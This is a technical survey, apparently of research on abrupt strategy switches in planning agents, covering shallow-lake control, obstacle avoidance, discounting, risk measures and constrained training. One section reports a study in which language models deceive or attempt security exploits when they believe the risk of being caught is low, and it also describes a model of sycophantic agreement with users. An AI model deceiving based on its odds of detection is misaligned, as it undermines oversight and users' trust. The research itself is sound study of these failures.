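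The smooth theory applies more directly to the policy than to the occupation measure. In a finite MDP with discounting, the reward and the safety cost are ratios of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. This rules out some of the functions for which typical behaviour is bad. *Generic minimizing behavior in semi-algebraic optimization* describes a convex function with a continuous slope for which even the usual regularity is not typical, and therefore works with semi-algebraic functions, which are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. The penalised score of a finite MDP is semi-algebraic for every λ.

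## How do switches arise when the agent plans over time?

An agent that plans ahead can reach a state from which two very different plans are equally good. The best plan leads to different long-run outcomes on either side of that state. Changing the penalty weight moves the dividing state, so a small adjustment can switch the agent's plan even if its situation has not changed. Because earlier actions have lasting effects on the environment, even an agent that always follows the best plan can show hysteresis.

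### Two plans of equal value

Optimal control is the mathematics of steering a system whose state changes over time. Over an infinite horizon, the planner chooses an action for every future moment to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) w(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity,

where w(t) is the net benefit at time t. The discount rate ρ does the same job as the discount factor γ, which equals e^(−ρ) per unit of time.

In 1978 the economist A. K. Skiba studied an economy in which each extra unit of capital at first raises output by more than the last, and later by less. In 1983 Dechert and Nishimura analysed a version in which time moves in discrete steps. They found that, depending on the discount rate, the best plan builds capital up to a positive level from any starting amount, runs it down to zero from any starting amount, or does one or the other depending on the starting amount. In the last case, there can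 be a starting amount from which both plans are optimal.

Economists call such a state a Skiba point, or a DNSS point after Dechert, Nishimura, Sethi and Skiba. Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener (2009), in *Genesis of indifference thresholds and infinitely many indifference points*, prefer "indifference point" for any state from which several optimal plans start. They call the state an "indifference threshold" if the plans lead to different long-run outcomes. Mathematicians also use the name Maxwell point.

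Indifference points also occur outside economics. *New Economic Model of Eutrophication of Shallow Lakes* (Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of counter-terrorism in which forceful operations attract new recruits and restrained ones do not. In the long run, the organisation is either nearly eradicated or remains large. At the indifference point, the courses leading to these two outcomes cost the same.

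### The shallow lake

The best-studied example is a lake up to three metres deep, surrounded by farms. Rain washes phosphorus from fertiliser into the water, where it feeds algae. The algae block the light, and the large water plants die. Those plants had held the sediment in place and sheltered the tiny animals that eat algae, so the water becomes cloudier still. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, reduces all this to one equation:

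ds/dt = a − bs + s²/(1 + s²).

Here s is the concentration of phosphorus in the water, a is the loading (the inflow from the farms), and b is the rate at which phosphorus settles into the sediment. The last term represents the feedback through algae and plants. All quantities are rescaled.

If b is above about 0.65, each constant loading leads to a single level of phosphorus. If b is between 0.5 and about 0.65, the lake has two fold points, so it turns cloudy at one loading and clears only at a much lower one. If b is 0.5 or below, a polluted lake stays polluted even if the farms stop using fertiliser.

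The manager's net benefit is w = log a − cs², where log a is the farmers' gain from fertiliser and cs² is the loss to anglers and tourists. So c is a penalty weight, like λ for the robot, and s² is the safety cost.

Suppose first that the manager must choose one loading and keep it forever. With b = 0.52 and c = 1.3, the best loading is about 0.072, and the clean lake tips at about 0.0735. Wagener considers such closeness typical of maximising behaviour and warns that a slightly wrong model or a small random shock could push the real lake past its tipping point.

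### How the manager chooses a plan

A manager who can vary the loading has to weigh each unit of fertiliser against its future harm. Pontryagin's maximum principle, the standard tool for such problems, introduces a shadow value p, the change in total future welfare from one more unit of phosphorus in the lake. It is negative. If we write g(s) = bs − s²/(1 + s²) for the net amount that leaves the water, an optimal plan has to satisfy

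- 1/a + p = 0, so the farmers' gain from a little more fertiliser equals the future harm it does, and
- dp/dt = 2cs + p(ρ + g′(s)), which keeps the shadow value consistent from one moment to the next.

Many paths satisfy both conditions, but in the lake problem the optimal ones all settle at a steady state, where a = g(s) and 2cs·g(s) = ρ + g′(s). The manager therefore finds the steady states, works out the paths that lead to each, and picks the path with the highest total.

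Wagener's main example has b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.03. The clean steady state has s ≈ 0.35 with a loading of 0.08, and the polluted one has s ≈ 1.76 with a loading of 0.21. The manager can follow a path to either steady state from any initial s between 0.58 and 1.21, and the two paths are equally good at about 0.85. Below that point, the manager permits very little fertiliser at first and gradually more as the water clears. Above it, the manager permits heavy use throughout.

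Once the lake has settled, the clean state yields a higher net benefit than the polluted state, at −2.54 per unit of time against −3.10. A manager who starts at s = 1 still chooses the polluted state, because cleaning the lake would mean a long period with little fertiliser, and discounting gives those early losses the most weight.

To find where the plans tie, Bayón and colleagues use a result of Skiba's that gives a candidate plan's total value from its first moment alone. For the lake it comes to

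[log a₀ − cs₀² − 1 + g(s₀)/a₀] / ρ,

where s₀ is the starting state and a₀ the first loading. For a given start, plans differ only in log a₀ + g(s₀)/a₀. This sum is lowest when a₀ = g(s₀), the loading that would keep the lake exactly as it is, and rises on both sides. A plan that starts well below that loading can therefore tie with one that starts well above it.

Their example has b = 0.65, c = 0.52 and ρ = 0.035, with steady states at 0.458 and 1.412 and an indifference point at about 0.839. A constant loading of 0.132 would hold the lake at that point. The clean plan starts with a loading of about 0.095 and the polluted plan with about 0.19, so the permitted fertiliser doubles as s passes 0.839. The lake itself has no fold points at b = 0.65, so a planner can switch abruptly even in an environment that responds smoothly to every constant action. The switch doesn't depend on the logarithmic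 benefit either, since Bayón and colleagues also found indifference points with a benefit that levels off at a maximum.

### When is the clean state optimal?

How switches arise depends on b, c and the discount rate ρ. The economist Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that any discount rate except zero is "ethically indefensible". When ρ = 0, the manager maximises the long-run average benefit, and Wagener shows that the steady states to compare are the same as when the loading is permanently fixed.

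| b | c | ρ | Starts from which the clean state is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.3 | 0 | All |
| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | None |
| 0.49 | 0.8 | 0 | Below about 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | All |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.03 | Below about 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.1 | None |

In the third row, the limit comes from the lake, because above 0.82 the phosphorus keeps rising even without fertiliser, although the manager would prefer clean water from any start. In the fifth row, the lake can recover from any start, and the limit comes from the manager's impatience. The last three rows describe the same lake with the same penalty weight, and raising only the discount rate changes the outcome from always clean to always polluted.

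Kiseleva and Wagener (2010), in *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields in the shallow lake model*, mapped how the discount rate moves the borders between these regions. They found that, for high rates, a proportional increase in c offsets an increase in ρ. The steady-state condition suggests why. Dividing it by ρ gives

2(c/ρ)s·g(s) = 1 + g′(s)/ρ,

and when ρ is large the last term hardly matters, which leaves only the ratio c/ρ. Someone who doubles a high discount rate has to roughly double the penalty weight to keep the same outcome. Governments do change their rates. Wagener mentions that the Netherlands replaced a standard 7 per cent a year with 2.5 per cent plus a margin that depends on the project.

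A high discount rate can also change the kind of border. At low rates, the loading usually jumps at an indifference point, and the manager moves the lake away from that point as fast as is worthwhile. At high rates, the loading can vary continuously with s, and an unstable steady state separates the two outcomes. A manager who starts close to that state keeps the loading near its steady-state level for a long time before moving the lake towards either outcome. Comparing only the first actions for two lakes that start close to the border, on opposite sides, would therefore not reveal that they reach different outcomes.

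### The general classification

Kiseleva and Wagener (2015), in *Bifurcations of optimal vector fields*, extended the analysis from the lake to a broad class of infinite-horizon problems whose state is a single number. Apart from exceptional cases, they found only three types of solution curve:

- a stable point, where the state stays put,
- a curve that leads away from an unstable steady state and approaches a stable one, and
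- a curve that starts at an indifference point and approaches a stable steady state.

They also characterise every bifurcation that typically occurs when one or two parameters vary. With one parameter, for example, a stable and an unstable steady state can merge at a fold, or an indifference point can turn into an unstable steady state or meet a stable one.

Most of these bifurcations depend on whole paths in the plane of s and p, so the steady states alone are not enough to find them. For the lake with b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, Pontryagin's conditions still have a clean steady state near s = 0.43. But a path from there to the polluted state now has a higher total value than staying, so the manager would leave the clean state even when starting in it. *From 0D to 1D spatial models using OCMat* (2015) reports another case in which the conditions have three steady states and only one is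 optimal.

Mohammadian Moghayer and Wagener prove a result on how an indifference threshold appears when the planner acts in discrete steps, as in an MDP. Their setting has two candidate steady states, low and high, and a parameter μ. Under their assumptions, there is a critical value of μ below which it is optimal to move to the high state from every start. Above it, both states attract nearby starts, and a threshold lies between them. At the critical value, starts at or below the low state lead to it, while starts just above it lead to the high state. At this value there are also infinitely many indifference points, which accumulate at the low state. From each, two different optimal plans lead to the high state.

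### What happens when the penalty weight changes

In Bayón and colleagues' lake model, raising c by one per cent, from 0.52 to 0.5252, moves the indifference point from a phosphorus level of 0.839 to about 0.88. If the lake is at 0.86, the best plan switches. The permitted loading falls at once from about 0.20 to 0.10, and the lake moves towards a phosphorus level of 0.46 instead of 1.41.

| Penalty weight c | Lake starts clean (0.46) | Lake starts at 0.86 | Lake starts polluted (1.41) |
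|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Becomes polluted | Becomes polluted | Stays polluted |
| 0.52 | Stays clean | Becomes polluted | Stays polluted |
| 0.5252 | Stays clean | Becomes clean | Stays polluted |
| 0.58 | Stays clean | Becomes clean | Becomes clean |

Solving the same equations for other weights shows that the manager abandons a clean lake when c falls below about 0.49, but cleans a polluted one only when c rises above about 0.56. Suppose a government lowers c from 0.52 to 0.48, waits until the lake is polluted, and then restores 0.52. The lake stays polluted, although the manager follows the best plan at every stage. The delivery robot picks its best route afresh each shift, regardless of its past routes, so it switches at λ = 5 in both directions. The manager's best plan depends on the lake's past because of the phosphorus already in the water, and retraining or replacing the planner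 would not change that.

As c falls from 0.52 to 0.49, the phosphorus level at the clean steady state rises only from 0.458 to 0.464, while the indifference point drops from 0.839 to just above that level. An operator who monitored only the water would therefore see almost no change until the manager gave up on keeping it clean. The distance between the steady state and the indifference point gives more warning, but measuring it requires working out the plan that the manager is not following.

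Adding planners can have the same effect as lowering the penalty weight. Wagener considers n identical towns that share a lake, each of which chooses its own loading to maximise its own welfare. If each town has a penalty weight of c, the candidate long-run states are those of a single manager with a weight of c/n. With two towns, the lake may therefore end up as if the weight had been halved, even if each town values clean water as much as a single manager would.

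All these comparisons assume that the planner treats the current value of c as permanent and makes a new plan after each change. A planner that expected c to keep drifting would face a different problem. In *Optimal Control of Saddle Node Bifurcations*, Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026) note that optimal control theory is not yet well established for folds in systems that change with time, and they offer conceptual work on the simplest such system.

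### More than one state variable

The classification covers only states described by a single number, but a delivery robot's state includes at least three: position, speed and battery charge. Grass wrote in *Numerical computation of the optimal vector field in a fishery model* (2010) that a comparable framework was still missing for two or more dimensions. Researchers mostly rely on numerical continuation. The computer starts from a steady state, where the solution is to stay put, then moves the starting state away in small steps, using each path as the first guess for the next. It repeats this for every candidate steady state, then compares the paths' values and looks for ties. Without a separate proof, the results are only candidates for the best plan.

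In higher dimensions, the ties form curves or surfaces instead of points. *Infinite time horizon spatially distributed optimal control problems with pde2path* (2019) locates one such tie for a lake whose phosphorus varies from place to place, by gradually blending one steady state into another and comparing two plans at each step. In *Optimal management and spatial patterns in a distributed shallow lake model*, Graß and Uecker (2018) found many candidate steady states with uneven phosphorus in a similar lake. They had to compare whole paths to establish that none of these states was optimal for the parameters they studied.

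A second dimension also allows weak Skiba points, where two equally good plans lead to the same steady state. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) describes an example from a lake model by Grass and colleagues that tracks phosphorus in the sediment as well as in the water. Both plans lead to a clean steady state, and one of them clears the water quickly and then lets the sediment adjust slowly. As c falls, the model goes from one clean steady state to two steady states with an ordinary Skiba point, and then to a single polluted one, the same order as in the one-dimensional lake.

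Simplifying the environment can make the borders easier to calculate. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021) describes a model by Reddy and colleagues that replaces the lake's curved feedback with two constant levels. This model still has a clean outcome, a polluted outcome and a Skiba point, but fairly simple inequalities determine which outcome is optimal.

Random disturbances are a more serious complication. *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake* (2023) points out that a lake with two steady states and a Skiba point behaves fundamentally differently once its equation includes noise. A large enough shock can push the lake across the border between the two outcomes, so its starting state no longer determines where it ends up. A manager might then see the lake start moving toward the other steady state without any change in c, ρ or the rule for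 setting the loading.

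## Which features of the environment flip the best strategy?

An agent's best strategy can switch under a fixed safety rule because of a change in its starting position, its distance from disaster, the risk it believes it faces, or the weight it gives to delay and uncertainty. In each case, an agent that always takes the best action switches abruptly at the indifference point, where two strategies are equally good. Smooth neural networks, noisy sensors and small samples turn some of these abrupt switches into rapid but continuous changes. A continuous change isn't always safer, because an action halfway between two good strategies can be worse than either.

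### Left or right of an obstacle

Two theorems by Zou and colleagues establish when a policy that varies smoothly with position can't be optimal or safe. Both use contractibility. Zou and colleagues call a set of states contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point without touching a forbidden state. For example, a loop of string on the floor can't shrink to a point without passing through a pillar if it surrounds the pillar, but it can if it lies beside it.

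If a robot's policy is continuous and its movements depend continuously on its position and actions, it can't safely reach a contractible goal region by a fixed time from every point on a loop around an obstacle. (Strictly, both relations must be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.) When the robot runs from every point on the loop, its possible positions at each later moment still form a loop, which moves and stretches but doesn't tear. If every run were safe, this loop would never touch the obstacle. If every run also ended in the goal region by the fixed time, the loop could shrink to a point there. The original loop would then have shrunk to a point without touching the obstacle, which is impossible because it surrounds the obstacle.

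This proves the infeasibility theorem, which rules out a safe continuous policy whenever the goal region is contractible but the set of starts is not. The theorem applies, for example, to a warehouse robot that may start anywhere around a pillar and must finish at one charging point.

The suboptimality theorem covers a car that always starts in front of the obstacle. If the best path from start A passes on the left and the best path from start B passes on the right, joining the two paths at their starts and at their ends makes a loop around the obstacle, so no continuous policy can produce both. A continuous policy can still be safe, but only by passing on the same side from every start, which makes the car take a long detour from some starts.

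Zou and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to pass a stationary obstacle and return to its line. They compared two standard training methods, which produce continuous policies, with their own. Their policy computes several candidate steering angles, gives each a weight, and uses the angle with the highest weight, so the steering jumps when another angle's weight becomes the highest. Across starting positions of +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the centre line, only their policy switched manoeuvres abruptly. A continuous policy adjusted its steering gradually and broke the safety constraint near the centre. In another task, a vehicle approached from the left and the car had to either speed up and pass ahead or brake and yield. Again, only their policy jumped between the two manoeuvres.

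They describe such violations as inevitable for a continuous policy. For a car that starts in front of the obstacle, their theorems support this only if the policy sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right, as the trained policies did. A policy that always passed on the left could be continuous and safe.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. One of the continuous policies earned about as much on average as the jumping policy and seemed to satisfy the constraint when started at random. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the failing starts are a minute fraction of possible starts. If the failing starts filled a band 1 centimetre wide in a lane 4 metres wide, a set of 100 random tests would have a 78 per cent chance of missing it entirely.

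The optimal policy jumps here, but a standard neural network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. This always leaves a band of positions where the network outputs intermediate steering angles, though a steeper slope makes the band narrower. For example, if the angle has to change by 0.2 radians between the two manoeuvres and the network's output changes by at most 20 radians per metre, the band is at least 1 centimetre wide.

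A real robot, a Geekplus M200 driving at 0.3 metres per second, hit an obstacle when it started from a central position under a continuous policy. Under the jumping policy, it avoided the obstacle from every starting position tested.

### Why a sharp rule needs a memory

A steering rule that switches abruptly at the centre line can fail when the car's sensors are slightly wrong. Suppose the car is just left of the line, but its sensor places it on the right. It steers right and crosses the line, and then another wrong reading sends it back. If this continues long enough, the car drives straight into the obstacle. De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, point out that arbitrarily small errors can have this effect.

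In one experiment, a simulated vehicle was trained to steer past an obstacle, with noise of magnitude 0.1 added to its measured sideways position. The vehicle passed on the left when it started at 0.15 and on the right when it started at −0.15, but crashed when it started at 0. The two outer starting positions were farther from the centre line than the noise magnitude, so the vehicle could not easily mistake which side it was on.

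The same thing happened in a task without an obstacle, where a point on a circle had to take the shorter way round to a target. When the point started directly opposite the target, the noise caused a delay instead of a collision, and the point was still near its starting place after four seconds.

Their remedy is to divide the space into two overlapping regions and train a separate policy for each. The controller stores which policy it is using and changes only when the vehicle leaves that policy's region. Suppose the overlap runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and the noise never exceeds 0.1. A vehicle in left mode changes to right mode only at a reading below −0.2, when its true position is below −0.1. To change back, it needs a reading above 0.2, which noise alone can't produce from that position.

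Engineers add this hysteresis on purpose, as in *Hysteresis-Based RL*. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) also uses a hysteresis region to prevent rapid switching between heading for the goal and going round an obstacle. The controller in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) stores a mode that selects one of two ways round the obstacle.

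The memory stops the vehicle from jumping back and forth, though the jump itself remains. It also makes the vehicle harder to predict from outside, because two vehicles at the same position in the overlap may steer in opposite directions if they arrived from different sides.

### From caution to gambling near disaster

An agent's distance from disaster can matter as much as its position relative to an obstacle. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, represents the agent's state as a single number, which could be a company's cash or a robot's battery charge. If the number falls to zero or below, the run ends with a large penalty. At each step, the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes the number by a fixed amount, and a risky action, which raises or lowers it at random. The reward is the change in the number, and the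 agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, with no built-in preference for or against risk.

Chen distinguishes two regimes. In growth, both actions gain on average and the risky one gains more. In decline, both lose on average and the risky one loses more. The main examples, with a discount factor of 0.95, are:

| | Growth | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 with probability 0.65, otherwise −30 | +30 with probability 0.4, otherwise −50 |
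| Average result of the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Penalty for disaster | 100 | 100,000 |
| Best action near disaster | Safe in the nearest 30 states | Risky in the nearest 16 states |

In both examples, the best action near disaster looks worse over a single step. The growing agent takes the safe action up to 30 because a loss of 30 would end the run. Above 30 it can survive one loss, so it takes the risky action, which gains more on average.

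In decline, every policy eventually ends in disaster, so the agent can only delay it. From a distance of 10, the safe action leads to disaster at the next step, with a discounted penalty of 95,000. The risky action has a 40 per cent chance of postponing disaster, which cuts the expected discounted penalty to about 87,000. Chen calls this gamble a "hail Mary". From a distance of 17, the safe action leaves the agent at 1, where it can still gamble at the next step, so waiting is better.

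A larger penalty doesn't make the declining agent more cautious, because it makes both options proportionally worse. As long as the penalty is large compared with the ordinary rewards, the choice at a distance of 10 is between a loss of about 95 per cent of the penalty and a loss of about 87 per cent.

The best strategy can switch at a fixed distance from disaster if the environment gets worse. When Chen's decline example is solved with different losses for the safe action, an agent at a distance of 10 should play safe if that action loses 9 per step, because it survives the next step. If the action loses 10, the agent should gamble at once. The lowest achievable expected discounted penalty also jumps, from about 80,000 to about 85,000. Unlike at a penalty-weight breakpoint, the old strategy suddenly loses most of its advantage, because its next step now ends in disaster.

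Chen solved the model exactly for 495 settings. In all 69 decline settings, the risky action was best nearest disaster. The results also include a "sharp discontinuity" where the safe action's gain equals the risky action's average gain. Far from disaster, the agent switches at that point simply because the two actions are about equally good.

Chen used Q-learning to check whether a learner would find the same strategies. This method estimates the value of each action from experience, without being given the rules of the environment. The agent trained for 500,000 runs from random starts and chose its action at random half of the time. Its estimated state values had a correlation of 0.980 with the exact ones in growth and 1.000 in decline, and both the cautious and gambling regions appeared. The learner could still switch at the wrong state despite these high correlations, because a small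 error in value can change the action near the border between regions, so Chen treats the result as a qualitative check.

Chen also added random errors to the result of each action, with a spread of up to half the size of a loss, and the regions remained. The noise makes the probability of immediate disaster vary gradually with the safe action's loss, so the score no longer jumps. An agent that always takes the best action still switches abruptly, but now at the point where the actions' scores are equal.

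The agent in the model has only two actions. If a declining agent could also stop without losing anything, disaster would no longer be certain and the agent would have no reason to gamble. Chen's result therefore applies to agents for which every available action makes things worse on average.

### What the agent believes about the risk

Chen's agent knows the odds in the exact solution. An agent that has to estimate them can behave differently in the same environment, depending on which estimates it is able to form. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an agent that chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty earns V_H for certain. Deception earns a larger amount, V_S, if it succeeds and a smaller amount, V_F, if someone catches the agent. If the agent believes that the probability of being caught is θ, it expects deception to earn (1 − θ)V_S + θV_F. This falls in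 a straight line as θ rises and equals the reward for honesty at

p_critical = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

The payoffs in the experiment were 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, so the critical probability of failure is 90 ÷ 200 = 0.45.

The agent's estimate of its chance of getting caught must stay within a fixed range. When it deceives, it sees how often it gets caught and adopts the estimate in that range closest to the true probability. While it stays honest, it learns nothing about the risk, so it may keep any estimate in the range. Xu and colleagues also assume that the true probability is above p_critical, which makes honesty the better choice.

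| Beliefs the agent can hold | Behaviour that can persist |
|---|---|
| All below p_critical ("structurally overconfident") | Only deception |
| On both sides of p_critical ("conflicted") | Honesty is stable, but deception can recur |
| All above p_critical ("structurally pessimistic") | Only honesty |

An overconfident agent never learns enough to stop deceiving. If the true risk is 0.9 and the highest it can believe is 0.1, it settles on 0.1. A conflicted agent stops deceiving once it has learned the true risk. But while it is honest, it doesn't test its belief about the risk, so it may come to believe that the risk is low and try deception again.

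If the true probability is below p_critical, deception is the better choice. The overconfident and pessimistic agents behave as before. For the conflicted agent, honesty and deception are now both stable, because if it deceives, it finds that the risk is low.

In the model, the agent's choice switches abruptly at the point where it expects deception and honesty to earn the same amount. Suppose an agent can only believe that the risk is 0.44. It expects deception to earn 0.56 × 100 − 0.44 × 100 = 12, so it deceives when honesty earns 11.9 and is honest when honesty earns 12.1. The size of the penalty can also affect whether an agent deceives, because p_critical depends on it. Xu and colleagues stress that the agent's beliefs decide this rather than the penalty, but their formula doesn't support such a sharp contrast. An agent that can believe in risks only up to 0.1 is overconfident when p_critical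 is 0.45. If the penalty for failure rose from 100 to more than 800, p_critical would fall below 0.1, and the same agent would be conflicted.

The researchers tested the model on six language models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each played a game in which it could behave honestly or attempt a security exploit. System prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model, made it overconfident, conflicted or pessimistic. The researchers set the true probability of being caught to 11 different values from 0 to 1. Each run lasted 50 steps, during which the language model could see the last ten results, and every condition was repeated ten times.

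Models with the overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even as detection became nearly certain, while those with the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when nobody could catch them. These flat results fit the theory, but they would also occur if the models simply followed a prompt about the risk and ignored the evidence. So they don't establish that a model without such a prompt has a fixed range of possible beliefs.

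The conflicted models' deception rate fell gradually rather than abruptly as the true risk rose, and it often stayed above zero beyond a risk of 0.45. Limited evidence alone could produce part of this gradual decline, even if an agent followed a rule with a sharp cutoff. For example, an agent that remembers ten attempts at deception and tries again if at most four of them failed would try again 85 per cent of the time at a true risk of 0.3, 38 per cent at 0.5 and 17 per cent at 0.6.

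Beliefs can also produce hysteresis. In another part of the work, an agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and earns a point if the user approves. It wrongly assumes that the two approval rates always add up to 1. Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreeing answers and 90 per cent of honest ones. An agent that always agrees infers that honesty would get 40 per cent approval, so it keeps agreeing, while one that is always honest infers that agreeing would get 10 per cent and stays honest. If approval of agreement drops to 49 per cent, the agreeing agent infers that honesty would get 51 per cent and switches. It then stays honest even if the rate returns to 60 per cent.

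Only honesty can persist when users approve of more than half of the honest answers and fewer than half of the answers that agree with them. If both approval rates are above one half, either behaviour can persist. If both are below, the agent keeps alternating, because whichever behaviour it tries makes the other look better. An agent with correct beliefs would choose the kind of answer with the higher approval rate.

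Xu and colleagues tested the same six models on a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts only honesty. Their behaviour varied most from run to run when both rates were high or both were low, and they switched most often when both were low. Neighbouring settings on the grid differed by about 0.1, so the results can't distinguish a jump at one half from a steep slope.

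### How much the agent values the future

Suppose a robot can collect 6 points now or 10 points after five steps. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 10γ⁵, which equals 6 when γ is about 0.903. The best strategy switches discontinuously at this tie. At γ = 0.90, the later reward is worth 5.90, so the robot takes the 6 points. At γ = 0.91, it is worth 6.24, so the robot waits. If the quick reward comes from a shortcut through a playground, and both figures already include the penalty for incidents, this change of 0.01 in γ determines whether the robot drives through the playground on every shift.

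The discount factor can describe the environment as well as the agent's patience. If a task has a 10 per cent chance of ending after every step, a reward one step later is worth 10 per cent less, so an agent that cares equally about all the rewards it receives should use γ = 0.9. A less reliable power supply, which makes the task more likely to end early, could therefore make the agent switch strategies without any change in its goals.

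Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why the number of breakpoints is finite. In an MDP with finitely many states, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many points. There are also finitely many deterministic policies, so the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the same division as a consequence of the classical theory.

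Unlike with a rising penalty weight, a strategy that stops being best as γ rises can become best again. An example from Grand-Clément and Petrik offers a choice of three actions:

- The first earns 1 point at once.
- The second earns 6 points after one step and loses 8 after two, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third earns 8/3 points after one step and loses 16/9 after two, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

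The immediate point is best when γ is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the agent prefers to gain 6 and then lose 8. Above 0.5, the immediate point is best again, except that it ties with the remaining action at 0.75. If the loss of 8 stands for harm to somebody, a very impatient agent avoids causing it only because the gain before it is too far away. A somewhat more patient agent cares about the gain but not enough about the harm. The harm itself deters the agent only when γ is above 0.5.

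They also prove that the best strategy can switch between two policies any number of times, at any chosen values of γ, if the environment has enough states. Finding the same safe strategy at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe at 0.4.

The set of optimal policies stops changing above some value of γ, which Grand-Clément and Petrik call the Blackwell discount factor. It can be very close to 1. An agent choosing between 100 points now and 100.01 points one step later switches to waiting at about γ = 0.9999. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites constructions with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) at the Blackwell discount factor grows roughly like 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. For 60 states, this is about a million, which corresponds to γ = 0.999999. A designer who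 trains at γ = 0.99 and assumes that greater patience would change nothing may therefore be wrong even in a small environment. Allamigeon and colleagues also improve the known limits on how close to 1 the Blackwell discount factor can be, for environments with whole-number rewards and transition probabilities that share a common denominator.

### How much the agent dislikes risk

Designers can also make an agent care about the spread of its results as well as their average. The entropic risk measure does this by replacing the expected total reward E[X] with

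(1/β) × log E[exp(βX)].

At β = 0, the calculation is defined as the ordinary average. Negative values of β make the agent cautious because bad results then dominate the calculation, and positive values make it seek risk.

Suppose one strategy always earns 6, and another earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The second averages 8, so an agent that cares only about the average takes it. As β falls below zero, the second strategy's score drops, and the two tie at β ≈ −0.075. A more cautious agent, with β below this value, takes the certain 6. The probability of losing 10 points therefore falls from 10 per cent to zero in one step, even though the rewards and odds haven't changed.

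Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, prove that this pattern holds generally for MDPs with a fixed number of steps. The optimal policy is constant over intervals of β and changes at a finite number of breakpoints. As with γ, the same policy may be optimal on several separate intervals. If the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, then with probability 1, at each breakpoint the policy changes in only one state at one time step.

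One example is an agent that has to walk past a cliff. Each move has a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by one in a random direction, so the quick route near the edge is dangerous. As β rises from −10 to 10, the preferred action changes in one square after another, and the agent accepts paths closer to the edge. In another example, a shop with room for ten items decides how much stock to order at each of ten steps. The algorithm found 20 different optimal policies. By choosing among them, the shop could cut the probability of earning no more than a quarter of the best average profit from about 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 79,000.

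Marthe and colleagues also give a safe distance, within which no switch can occur. If β is not zero and one policy is uniquely best, that policy stays best for any change in β of up to

(|β|/2) × the smallest value of (action gap ÷ h),

where h is the number of the time step and the smallest value is taken over all states, steps and alternative actions. Suppose β = −1, every gap is at least 0.2, and there are ten steps. The designer can then change β by at least 0.01 without changing the policy. The rewards in this result lie between −1 and 1 per step. Like the action-gap test for penalties, it is cautious.

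An agent can switch behaviour while its patience and risk aversion stay fixed, because the two interact. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) recounts a 1976 example by Stratton Jaquette. At every second step, an agent chooses between gamble f, which averages 2 points, and the less risky gamble g, which averages 1.4. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Discounting shrinks a gamble's stakes, and an agent with entropic risk aversion cares less about risk when the stakes are small. It prefers g only while the discount factor is above about 0.456. The factor is 1 at the first choice, so the agent takes g. It is 0.25 at the second choice and keeps shrinking, so the agent takes f from then on.

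## Do trained agents switch where the optimal agent would?

Trained agents often do not switch where the optimal agent would. A training method that adjusts the penalty weight λ can keep moving the agent back and forth across a breakpoint. An agent that learns by small improvements can keep its strategy long after a better one has appeared. A training run can also stay for a long time on a simple strategy that isn't optimal at any setting. A trained agent's switching point therefore depends on how it learns, as well as on the rewards and costs that determine the optimal agent's breakpoints.

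### A multiplier that never settles

Most training methods for a risk budget d alternate between a primal step, which improves the policy for the current λ, and a dual step, which adds α times the excess over the budget to λ. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 0.25, λ starts at 4.9, α = 1, and the primal step always finds the best route for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Best route | Incidents minus budget | Next λ |
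|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | C | +0.15 | 5.05 |
| 2 | 5.05 | B | −0.15 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 | C | +0.15 | 5.05 |

The best policy within this budget drives routes B and C equally often. The robot does so over many rounds, averaging exactly 0.25 incidents per shift, but no single round produces that policy. If the company stops training and installs the latest version, it gets a robot that averages either 0.1 or 0.4 incidents per shift. A smaller α doesn't help. With α = 0.01, λ moves by only 0.0015 per round and looks settled on a graph, but the robot still alternates between the two routes.

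A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but it can still go round in circles. Let p be the share of shifts on which the robot drives C, and suppose training changes p in proportion to the gain in the penalised score. The two steps then become

dp/dt = 1.5 − 0.3λ and dλ/dt = 0.3(p − 0.5).

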